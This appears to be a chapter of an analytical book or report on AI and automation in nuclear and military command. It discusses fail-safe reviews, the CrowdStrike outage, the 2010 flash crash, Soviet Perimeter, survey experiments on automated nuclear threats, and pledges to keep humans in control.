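Tests can only find problems in the systems that somebody decides to test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants governments to look more widely through fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In the organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that take account of AI.

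Williams argues that, with AI, three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. The people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officers do not understand the models, so a review team would need both.

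There are very many systems to review. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 for nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many other sensors and networks across the armed services feed into them or could. Williams wants the reviews to extend beyond nuclear command because AI used for intelligence or cyber operations can also affect how leaders interpret a warning.

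An incident in the spring of 2026 supports this broader scope. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) draws on CNN's reporting of the incident. The title overstates the facts, since preparing to stop a ship is some way from war. The model had no authority over any weapon, and a review limited to nuclear command would probably never have examined it.

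A fail-safe review could begin by listing every place where AI output can reach a nuclear decision, directly or indirectly. Reviewers could then trace which of these rely on the same model or database, and ask what officers would see if it failed. Senators Hart and Goldwater did similar work on NORAD's computers in 1980, after the false alarms. A regular review would look for such weaknesses before they caused a false alarm.

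A review team that reports every few years will struggle to keep up with models that change every few months, so major updates should trigger a smaller review. Much of the work would also be secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the reviewers were independent. Civil nuclear power has regulators separate from the companies that run the plants, and the regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States have already published joint principles for AI in nuclear facilities (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). Military reviewers need similar independence from the commanders and contractors whose systems they examine.

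### How much evidence is enough?

The more harm one mistake could do, the more evidence is needed. Suppose a country will accept an average of one death every ten years from a system's mistaken actions. The table uses the 3/n formula to show how long the system would need to go without a mistake.

| Mistaken action | Deaths | Acceptable frequency | Clean years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a friendly fighter | 2 | Once in 20 years | 60 |
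| Shooting down an airliner | 290 | Once in 2,900 years | 8,700 |
| Starting a nuclear war | 100 million | Once in a billion years | 3 billion |

The numbers are invented, but changing them tenfold would not alter the conclusion for the last row, that no test record could justify letting a machine start a nuclear war on its own. For the second row, designers would have to reduce the danger in other ways, such as by preventing the system from firing near airline routes.

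Many systems have much less authority than this and need less evidence. A reasonable scheme would add requirements at each level:

| What the system may do | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|
| Summarise or draft for an officer | Error rates measured with the officers who will use it, and a checkable source for each important claim |
| Raise an alarm or recommend an action | Also replays, attacks by hired testers and a silent trial on live data |
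| Act unless a person stops it | Also exercises in which crews stop it in time, and proof that the stop command works in every mode |
| Act with no chance for a person to stop it | Also strict limits on where and when it can act, and a clean record long enough for the harm it could still do |

The first level needs evidence too, as the report about the Chinese ship showed. That evidence should come from the people who will do the work, because a model's error rate may depend on who is asking. This is the idea behind *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). A developer who knows the model's weaknesses may get better answers from it than a tired analyst on a night shift.

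If an armed force cannot gather the evidence for one level, it can still use the system at the level below. The force should also decide before testing which results would keep the system out of service. The Army sent Patriot to Iraq despite the misclassifications in its tests.

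## What happens when automated systems fail or react together?

Automated systems that are reliable individually can be dangerous in large numbers. A shared fault can disable them all at once, or one system's response can set off another's. In July 2024 a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. In May 2010 trading programs, each following its own rules, helped push American share prices down by about 5% in less than five minutes.

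Testing automated systems one at a time doesn't show whether they will fail or react together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing their computers on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one hospital is down on a typical day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all the failures come from one program that every hospital uses, all 1,000 hospitals go down together on one day in 1,000, with no working neighbours to take their patients, and none go down on the other days. Each hospital's own record looks the same in both cases.

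### A file with one field too many

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where it can detect attacks that start before other programs have loaded. An error there crashes the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of Falcon went first to the company's staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid updates, which contained patterns for recognising attackers' new methods, were not released in stages. Attackers can use a new method against thousands of organisations within hours, so sending out the patterns quickly was part of the defence.

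The fault dated from February 2024, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). A new version of Falcon added a template for spotting attacks that abuse the channels programs use to exchange data. The template listed 21 values to compare, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.

Nobody noticed the missing value for nearly five months because the tests never made Falcon look for it. All 12 automated test cases and the patterns CrowdStrike released in March and April had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. Those releases worked, but they didn't show what would happen when a pattern needed the 21st value.

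On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file with a pattern that required its Falcon security software to check a 21st value, but Falcon supplied only 20. The program that checked files before release was written to expect 21 values, so it passed the file. When Falcon tried to read the 21st value, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed the computer.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed, and technicians had to fix many of these by hand. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines belonged to organisations that run critical services. Infosecurity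 Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) lists airlines, banks, media and healthcare among the sectors disrupted.

### The price of waiting an hour

CrowdStrike now releases rapid updates in stages too. It sends each file to a small group of computers first and looks for crashes and other problems before sending it to a larger group. Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates. Falcon now checks that a value exists before reading it.

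If the July file had gone to 1% of the computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But staged release also leaves the other 99% without the new protection for longer. Suppose one rapid update in 1,000 has a fault this serious. Waiting an hour after the first 1% then prevents an average of

0.99 × 8,500,000 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 8,400 crashes per update.

The wait is worthwhile unless attackers would break into more than 8,400 of the waiting computers during that hour. If a break-in does ten times as much harm as a crash, that threshold falls to 840. Most new attack methods probably spread more slowly than that, so staging should be the rule, except when an attack is already spreading fast.

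A one-hour trial would have been enough to reveal the fault in July 2024, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file, but it would not reveal a fault that builds up over many hours, like the one in Patriot's clock.

### Selling faster because trading was faster

The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 happened without a faulty file. The staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a report. Its summary appears in Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

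Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale, in which people and programs had taken account of price and time, needed more than five hours for its first 75,000 contracts.

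High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold contracts for long, so they soon began selling too. Their sales increased the trading volume, which caused the fund's program to sell faster.

A simplified model shows how the two rules reinforced each other. Traders pass on each contract the fund sells, leading to k trades within a minute. For every contract the program sold in that minute, it sells 0.09k in the next. The fund's sales die down if k is below about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09) and grow if k is above it. Neither the fund nor the traders could have found this threshold by testing only their own program.

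Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7% in those few seconds.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer automatically paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased, more buyers appeared, and the price soon began to recover. The fund's program kept selling under the same rule until about 2:51, but it did far less harm now that there were enough buyers, and prices rose.

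The fund did not cause the crash by itself. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net sales by investors of its kind. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the regulators' explanation did not convince everyone in the industry. The timing strongly suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but one event can't prove it.

### When everyone pauses separately

Other automatic pauses made things worse. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data. Each firm had good reason to stop, but when many stopped together, some shares had almost no buyers left, and programs with orders to sell at any price sold them for as little as a penny. Over the next 15 minutes, most prices returned to normal as people checked their data and resumed trading.

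After the flash crash of May 2010, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 p.m. prices. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a common rule for individual shares that the SEC approved that June. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. This pauses buyers and sellers together, so sellers cannot keep selling after buyers have withdrawn.

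### Could two armies do the same?

Opposing military systems might escalate in a similar way, an outcome some analysts call a "flash war". Suppose two countries' drones patrol a disputed border. Country A's software responds to each hostile move by sending 1.2 times as many drones as country B just sent, while country B's sends 0.9 times as many as country A. Each round of two responses multiplies the number by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so a clash that starts with ten drones involves about 100 after 30 rounds, or five minutes if each round takes ten seconds.

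If B's software used 0.8 instead, each round would multiply the number by 0.96 and the clash would die out. Engineers in A who guessed 0.8 would therefore conclude from their simulations that their system was safe. A false alarm on either side could start the first round.

A runaway exchange of attacks between armies would be harder to contain than the 2010 flash crash, because war lacks four protections that markets have. No referee can halt both sides at once, and a country that pauses alone risks giving its enemy an advantage. A missile strike can't be cancelled afterwards, as some trades can. Armed forces also hide the rules their systems follow from each other. Trading firms do the same, but an exchange records every order, and regulators could question both buyers and sellers after the crash. Finally, a very low price attracts buyers who hope to profit, while a growing attack attracts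 nobody with a reason to calm it down.

The analogy is weaker on how such an exchange would start. Trading programs constantly affect each other, but a Phalanx gun shoots at an incoming missile and does nothing to the ship that fired it. Two navies could leave such guns in automatic mode all day without creating a loop, which would require systems authorised to strike back at the other side's forces. Weapons also take time to reach their targets and are limited in number, which gives commanders some chance to intervene.

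No known war has started as a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate by reacting to each other. In 2003 a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and its pilot fired at the battery, but one side of that exchange was human, and it went no further. The argument does not show that a flash war is likely, but it is a good reason to keep automatic defence separate from automatic counterattack.

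### Attackers that never need a break

Automated attackers and defenders are most likely to meet first on computer networks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the agency's finding that attackers were using software originally built to test defences, in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. They could find a forgotten password or access key in minutes.

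A defender who needs an hour to approve each response will struggle against fast attacks. But the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, thinks autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports his view that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers because they have to keep the business running, whereas an attacker needs only to find something that works. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats one of the NCSC's examples, a firewall change that waits for approval because nobody is sure what it might break.

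How much a defender should automate depends largely on how easily people can undo the response:

| Automatic response | How people can undo it | Harm that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | Reconnect it | An hour of lost work |
| Isolate a computer that runs hospital equipment | Reconnect it | Harm to a patient |
| Shut down a whole network | Restart it, perhaps over several days | Missed treatments, flights or payments |
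| Erase an infected computer | Restore a backup, if there is one | Lost data and evidence |
| Attack the computer the intrusion came from | Often impossible | Damage to an innocent owner whose computer the attacker had taken over |

Isolating an office laptop is easy to justify. If a false alarm takes an hour from one person and a correct response saves 100 people an hour each, the threshold H/(H + A) is 1/101, or about 1%. The last response on the list is the most likely to start an exchange between states, and it should need a person's approval.

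The CrowdStrike outage shows that a reversible mistake can still do lasting harm. The company reversed its mistake in 78 minutes, but its customers took days to recover. The harm also depends on how many machines are affected. An automated rule that isolates one laptop by mistake is a nuisance, but if a faulty update made every laptop look infected, the same rule could isolate all of them. An attacker might even cause false alarms deliberately so that the defences shut down the organisation.

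Some of the pressure to respond in seconds is avoidable, as it was for the USS Stark. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their activity was still easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before an attack, when people still have time to check a proposed repair. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes this kind of hardening among the main defensive uses of AI. Automatic repairs should still go out in stages, because a bad one could cause another outage like CrowdStrike's.

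### Variety and limits

An organisation can protect itself from shared failures by buying from more than one supplier, though it will then have smaller failures more often. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance per year of a fault that disables all its customers' computers. With one supplier, the organisation has a 1% chance of losing all its computers. With two suppliers that fail independently, each covering half the computers, it has about a 2% chance of losing half and a one-in-10,000 chance of both failing in the same year.

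That is a good trade for a hospital if half its computers can keep the emergency department open. The hospital should therefore put both products in every department, instead of giving one to the wards and the other to the operating theatres. Using two products makes more work for technicians and gives attackers a second product in which to look for weaknesses. The benefit is smaller if both products depend on the same cloud service or AI model.

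Limiting how fast and how widely automated systems can act helps both when several fail in the same way and when they react to each other. A security program might isolate up to 20 office laptops an hour on its own, then alert a person when it reaches the limit. A false alarm could then do little damage before somebody looked at it. But a fast attack could infect hundreds of machines while the program waited, so the person on call must be able to raise the limit within minutes.

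A country can also limit how its automated systems respond to an enemy's without knowing what rule the enemy's systems follow. If country A's drones never answer with more than 0.8 times the force they face, the clash grows only if country B's drones answer with more than 1.25 times the force they face (1 ÷ 0.8). Country A could also let software shoot down incoming weapons but require an officer to approve any attack on the forces that launched them. An enemy who learned of these limits might exploit them, but A's officers could still order a stronger response.

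### A line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed the agreement the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which also included plans for more talks in November. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the presidents' summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement.

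A channel like this is too slow to work like a trading pause. E-Minis fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and officials might need longer than that to reach someone with the authority to answer. The channel could be much more useful in the following hour, when leaders are deciding whether a machine's action was deliberate. If an American drone fired because of a software fault, Washington could tell Beijing so and say it had grounded the others. The models in Payne's simulated crises never made such an admission.

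Beijing might suspect a trick, so the message should include something Beijing can check, such as the withdrawal of the remaining drones. The channel could also help after an outage like CrowdStrike's. When airlines, banks and hospitals all lose their computers on the same morning, a government may suspect an attack before engineers find the faulty file.

Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that the two governments "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. The governments could start by agreeing on what to report, including which system acted, what it did and whether it has stopped. Regular exercises would show whether the right people answer calls at night.

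## Should nuclear retaliation ever be automatic?

Automatic nuclear retaliation would add very little to deterrence for a country whose submarines can survive a first strike, and one mistake by the system could start a nuclear war. The idea persists because an attacker might kill a country's leaders and cut their communications in the first minutes of a war, leaving nobody to order retaliation. Strategists call this decapitation. If an enemy believes it can do this, striking first looks less dangerous.

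A government that fears a decapitation strike can better protect its leaders and communications, authorise other people to retaliate if the leaders die, or automate some or all of the retaliation process.

### Perimeter and its duty crew

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, combined a machine with advance authority for a few officers to retaliate. It went on duty in 1985. The American analyst Bruce Blair made it public in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, later described it to Western writers.

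According to Yarynich, Perimeter lay mostly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. *Delegating Destruction*, by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), describes how the system worked once activated. A network of sensors monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, the system checked its communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link worked, the leaders kept launch authority. If it didn't, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred that authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The duty crew there could then launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

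Accounts disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman writes that the Soviet Union considered a version with no crew but did not build it. Some Russian press reports describe a system that could launch by itself. It is also unclear how free the crew would have been to refuse. The person on duty might have been a minister sent to the bunker for the crisis or a junior officer trained to follow the procedure. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service, but outsiders do not know what changes Russia has made to it.

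In the better-documented version, launch authority passed to the crew automatically, but the crew still decided whether to launch. Their veto may have been weak, because they would have known only that the sensors had detected an explosion and that Moscow was not answering, and they had no obvious way to check either.

Perimeter was still much safer than a machine that fires on a warning. A satellite error like the one Petrov faced could not have set it off, because it needed signs of an explosion on Soviet soil. But its two tests were not independent. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident near a communications centre, it could have triggered the sensors and cut the link at the same time.

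Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths could wait for proof of an attack. This is a serious argument for the system, but Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it could reassure Soviet leaders but not deter American ones.

### The case for an American version

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, and have since renewed the argument. They argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to recognise an attack and respond. They propose an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the American response according to decisions a president had made beforehand, so that an enemy would gain nothing by destroying Washington first.

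The usual objection is that the United States already has a force that would survive an attack. It has 14 ballistic missile submarines, and an attacker cannot expect to find all of those that are at sea. Lowther and McGiffin's best reply is that submarines need an order to launch, and an attack on the country's leaders might kill everyone who could give one.

A government can solve that problem with people. The United States has a line of succession to the president and aircraft that can send orders to submarines. In Britain, each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, who opens it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it, or leave the choice to the commander. An attacker can't know what the letter says, and the commander will have had hours or days to find out what happened before reading it.

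Aambø's deterrence formula suggests that a machine would add little deterrence. Suppose an attacker thinks the existing system would retaliate with a probability of 90%, and a machine would raise this to 99%. According to the formula, the existing system already deters any attacker whose gain would be less than nine times the harm it would suffer. The machine would make a difference only against an attacker that expected to gain between nine and 99 times as much as it would lose in a nuclear war, and it's hard to imagine such an attacker.

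The second objection is false alarms. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that an enemy will attempt a decapitating strike, and a machine would halve that chance. The machine would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If a mistaken launch does as much harm as an attack, the machine is worth having only if it launches by mistake less than once every 2,000 years on average. By the 3/n formula, testers would need about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch to show this.

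Automating retaliation also removes the chance to stop. After a single explosion, a president could ask whether the other side had fired by accident or whether a third country was responsible, and might then accept an apology or respond on a far smaller scale than planned. Once deterrence has failed, carrying out the threat mostly adds deaths, and a surviving leader may decide against it.

The argument for automation is stronger for a country with few missiles and no submarines that would survive a first strike. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the forces' command system, though this may mean standing orders for officers rather than a computer. But a country in this position usually has few sensors, so it would have the most trouble telling a false alarm from a real attack.

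### Throwing away the steering wheel

The threat of nuclear retaliation is weaker if an attacker thinks a surviving leader might hold back. In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling explained how giving up control can make such a threat more credible. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees it in time, and if both drivers do it, they crash.

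Schelling also described a milder method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader's threat to start a nuclear war over a small territory isn't believable, because the war would destroy the leader's own country too. But the leader can believably take steps that create a small risk of war for both countries, such as putting missiles on alert. If the opponent would lose 10 by backing down and 1,000 in a nuclear war, it should back down once the risk of war rises above 1%.

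Even when missiles are on alert, a person still has to launch them and may lose their nerve, which a computer would not. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, writes that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Perimeter was meant to respond to an attack, but an attacking country could also use automated launch. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives the example of Russia invading Estonia or Poland and using an automated nuclear threat to keep the rest of NATO out.

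### Estonia, 2030

To test whether such a threat would work, Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. All participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if its missiles or strike aircraft attacked his forces there. In one version, Putin would order the launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if the early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat.

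Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line and said whether Britain should join in crossing it.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both |
| Was the automated threat more credible? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% for each |
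| Did it make people readier to back down? | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did an accidental launch seem likelier? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first public survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. The automated version said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might let a person override the computer.

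Neither main effect appeared clearly in all three samples. The public found the automated threat more believable, but in the second survey it did not clearly make them more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, although they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither.

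### What 117 MPs can reveal

A nine-point difference among 117 MPs is about ten or eleven people. Each MP also read both versions, so some may have noticed what had changed and guessed what the researchers expected. Still, 117 is almost a fifth of the House of Commons, and surveys rarely reach so many politicians.

The larger problem is that answering a questionnaire is different from making a decision in a crisis. Most MPs would have no part in the decision. A prime minister would consult allies, read secret intelligence, and perhaps talk to Moscow privately, and would feel a fear that no survey can reproduce. Public opinion would also matter, but the MPs in the Estonia experiment had no polls to consult. *Atomic Responsiveness*, which tested how public opinion affects elite views on nuclear weapons, found that it strongly influenced how credible participants thought another country's nuclear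 threats were.

The scenario also specified that the machine was on, a point real leaders would argue about. Even with confirmation from two intelligence services, the MPs put the chance of a launch at only 39%. Many of them apparently expected the system to fail or somebody to stop it. In a real crisis there would be more room for doubt. The experiment can therefore show that automation can change minds and that a leader might be tempted to try it, but the nine points don't forecast the size of the effect in a real crisis.

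An automated threat can deter more often and still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose that when Putin controls the launch, NATO crosses his line half the time, and he carries out the threat in 39% of those cases, as the MPs guessed. The chance of nuclear use is 0.5 × 0.39, or about 20%. Now suppose automation makes NATO nine points less likely to cross the line, but the machine always fires if NATO crosses it. The chance of nuclear use is then 41%, about double, before counting any false alarms. The risk rises because automation removes the leader's option to back out when the threat fails to deter.

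The trigger in the scenario would also make false alarms likely. Perimeter required an explosion, while this system would react to an early-warning report that aircraft had deployed. A NATO exercise could produce that kind of report. Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to prepare for a rival that builds such a system, but they say their results are not an argument for building one.

### Promises in writing and on television

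Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. Schwartz and Horowitz, however, write that Russia has made no such pledge. They may differ on what counts as a pledge, such as whether a remark by an official is enough.

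The broadest wording comes from a paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to a nuclear treaty conference in 2022. They promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise could cover warning and advice as well as the launch.

In November 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru, both governments published accounts in which the leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had agreed on this. The accounts did not define control or set up a way to verify it, and neither government took on a treaty obligation.

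The United States made a related commitment in the defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2024. The act states, as policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill would have gone further by banning spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it, and the policy statement is easier to reinterpret than a spending ban would have been.

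The day after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a much larger claim, but he made it in a television interview. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

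The first agreement would ban using a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Both navies would surely refuse that ban, since China has similar guns. The second would allow such use, but somebody would have to define "major".

The official Chinese account is narrower. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, but it mentions neither weapons nor an agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work. Until one of them does, the 2024 wording is the firmer commitment, even though it covers less.

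| Promise | Form | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Joint paper | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
| United States and China, November 2024 | Matching written accounts | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| American law, December 2024 | Statement of policy | Carrying out the president's decision |
| United States and China, November 2026 | An American official's description | "Any military decisions" or "major military actions" |

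### What a promise leaves open

Perimeter could satisfy most of these promises, because a crew had to approve the launch. Even a fully automatic system might satisfy a loose reading of them, if a president's decision to switch it on counted as the human decision. A useful promise would require a person to decide after the attack, with the power to refuse.

The 2024 wording also doesn't cover the work that comes before a decision, some of which AI already does. In his 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball notes that in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, called AI "integral" to its mission, especially for interpreting large amounts of data. Kimball adds that some advocates want AI to help commanders and even the president select their options.

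A promise that a human will make the final decision may protect least during option planning. Suppose a staff could think of eight responses to a warning, three of which use no force. If software ranks the eight by how quickly the military can carry them out and shows the president only the first three, all three may be strikes. The president still makes the decision, as promised, but without seeing any option that avoids force. A person drawing up the list could make the same mistake, but a software ranking rule would shape every list until somebody noticed.

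AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching the missiles has distracted researchers and officials from more realistic threats. Few people want an automatic launch system, so the paper is right about priorities, but the promise not to build one is still worth having. Countries would give up almost nothing by keeping it, and one that made an automated threat like the one over Estonia would be publicly breaking it.

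### Checking software that a rival cannot see

Arms inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check for software that launches them, because the software isn't visible and engineers can install or remove it in minutes. Governments also won't show their launch software to rivals, who would look for ways to attack it.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year before it expired in early 2026. Suppose a country has 100 launch posts and secretly automates five. Inspectors who visit 18 at random have about a 64% chance of reaching at least one of the five. Those odds would deter most cheating if the inspectors were looking for hidden missiles and recognised them every time. But if they have only a one-in-ten chance of recognising the hidden software at each automated post they visit, their chance of catching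 the cheating falls to about 9%.

Equipment is easier to check than code. Two countries could agree that every launch circuit will have a physical gap that only a person can close, such as a key switch with no motor or data line attached. An inspector could examine the switch without seeing the code. But the inspected country would have to let foreigners into its most secret rooms, and it could still build a second circuit somewhere else.

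Each side could also give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of its launch software, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program. After an accident, a government could disclose the program and prove that nobody had rewritten it to hide the cause. The fingerprint can't prove that this program was the one running, so it would help more with an investigation than with preventing a breach.

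A government that automates its missiles to frighten a rival has to tell the rival, which would reveal the violation. It also has to make the claim believable, which is difficult for the same reason that a promise of human control is difficult to check. The hardest violation to detect would be a secret system, like Perimeter in the 1980s, that a government builds to reassure itself. Spies and defectors are more likely than inspectors to find such a system.

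A promise to keep a person in control does not depend entirely on trusting the other side. If China automated its missiles, the United States would be in more danger, but automating its own would not reduce that danger and would add a second machine that could make a mistake. A limit on warheads is different, because a country that honours it may fall behind one that cheats.

### The proposals of 2026

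Most of the proposals from 2026 try to make the general promise more specific. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or ways to hold each other to account. He proposes that the major nuclear powers formally commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI in a command system from taking actions that lead towards nuclear use. Finally, he proposes that nuclear-armed states give up plans for prompt retaliation and agree that nuclear weapons are only for deterring nuclear attack.

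A binding agreement would settle what counts as a promise and who has made one, but its prospects look poor for now. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An agreement limited to nuclear launch would require far less of him than general regulation, and Trump, Xi and Putin now have a forum in which to raise it. They discussed nuclear arms that same day, in what Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) describes as the first three-way talks between them.

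Firebreaks are more practical, because a country can install them on its own. A simple one would let AI report a possible attack but give it no connection to the systems that raise the alert level of bombers or missiles. After the false alarms of June 1980, Strategic Air Command added a similar break by checking the sensors before it sent crews to their bombers. The fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes would be a good way to find where such breaks are missing. A country's firebreaks would make it safer even though its rivals could not easily confirm that they were in place.

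Ending prompt retaliation would do the most good, because it would remove the main reason for automation, which is the need to launch within minutes. Outsiders could also partly verify the change. If a country stored its land-based warheads away from their missiles, inspectors could confirm it. Putting the warheads back would take time, and satellites might detect the activity.

Supporters of prompt launch reply that an enemy could then destroy the land-based missiles before they were ready. They are right, and this would matter greatly to a country with no other nuclear forces, but the United States and Russia would still have their submarines. Spending on communications that reach those submarines after an attack would protect both countries against decapitation better than an automatic launch system, and someone could still decide not to fire.
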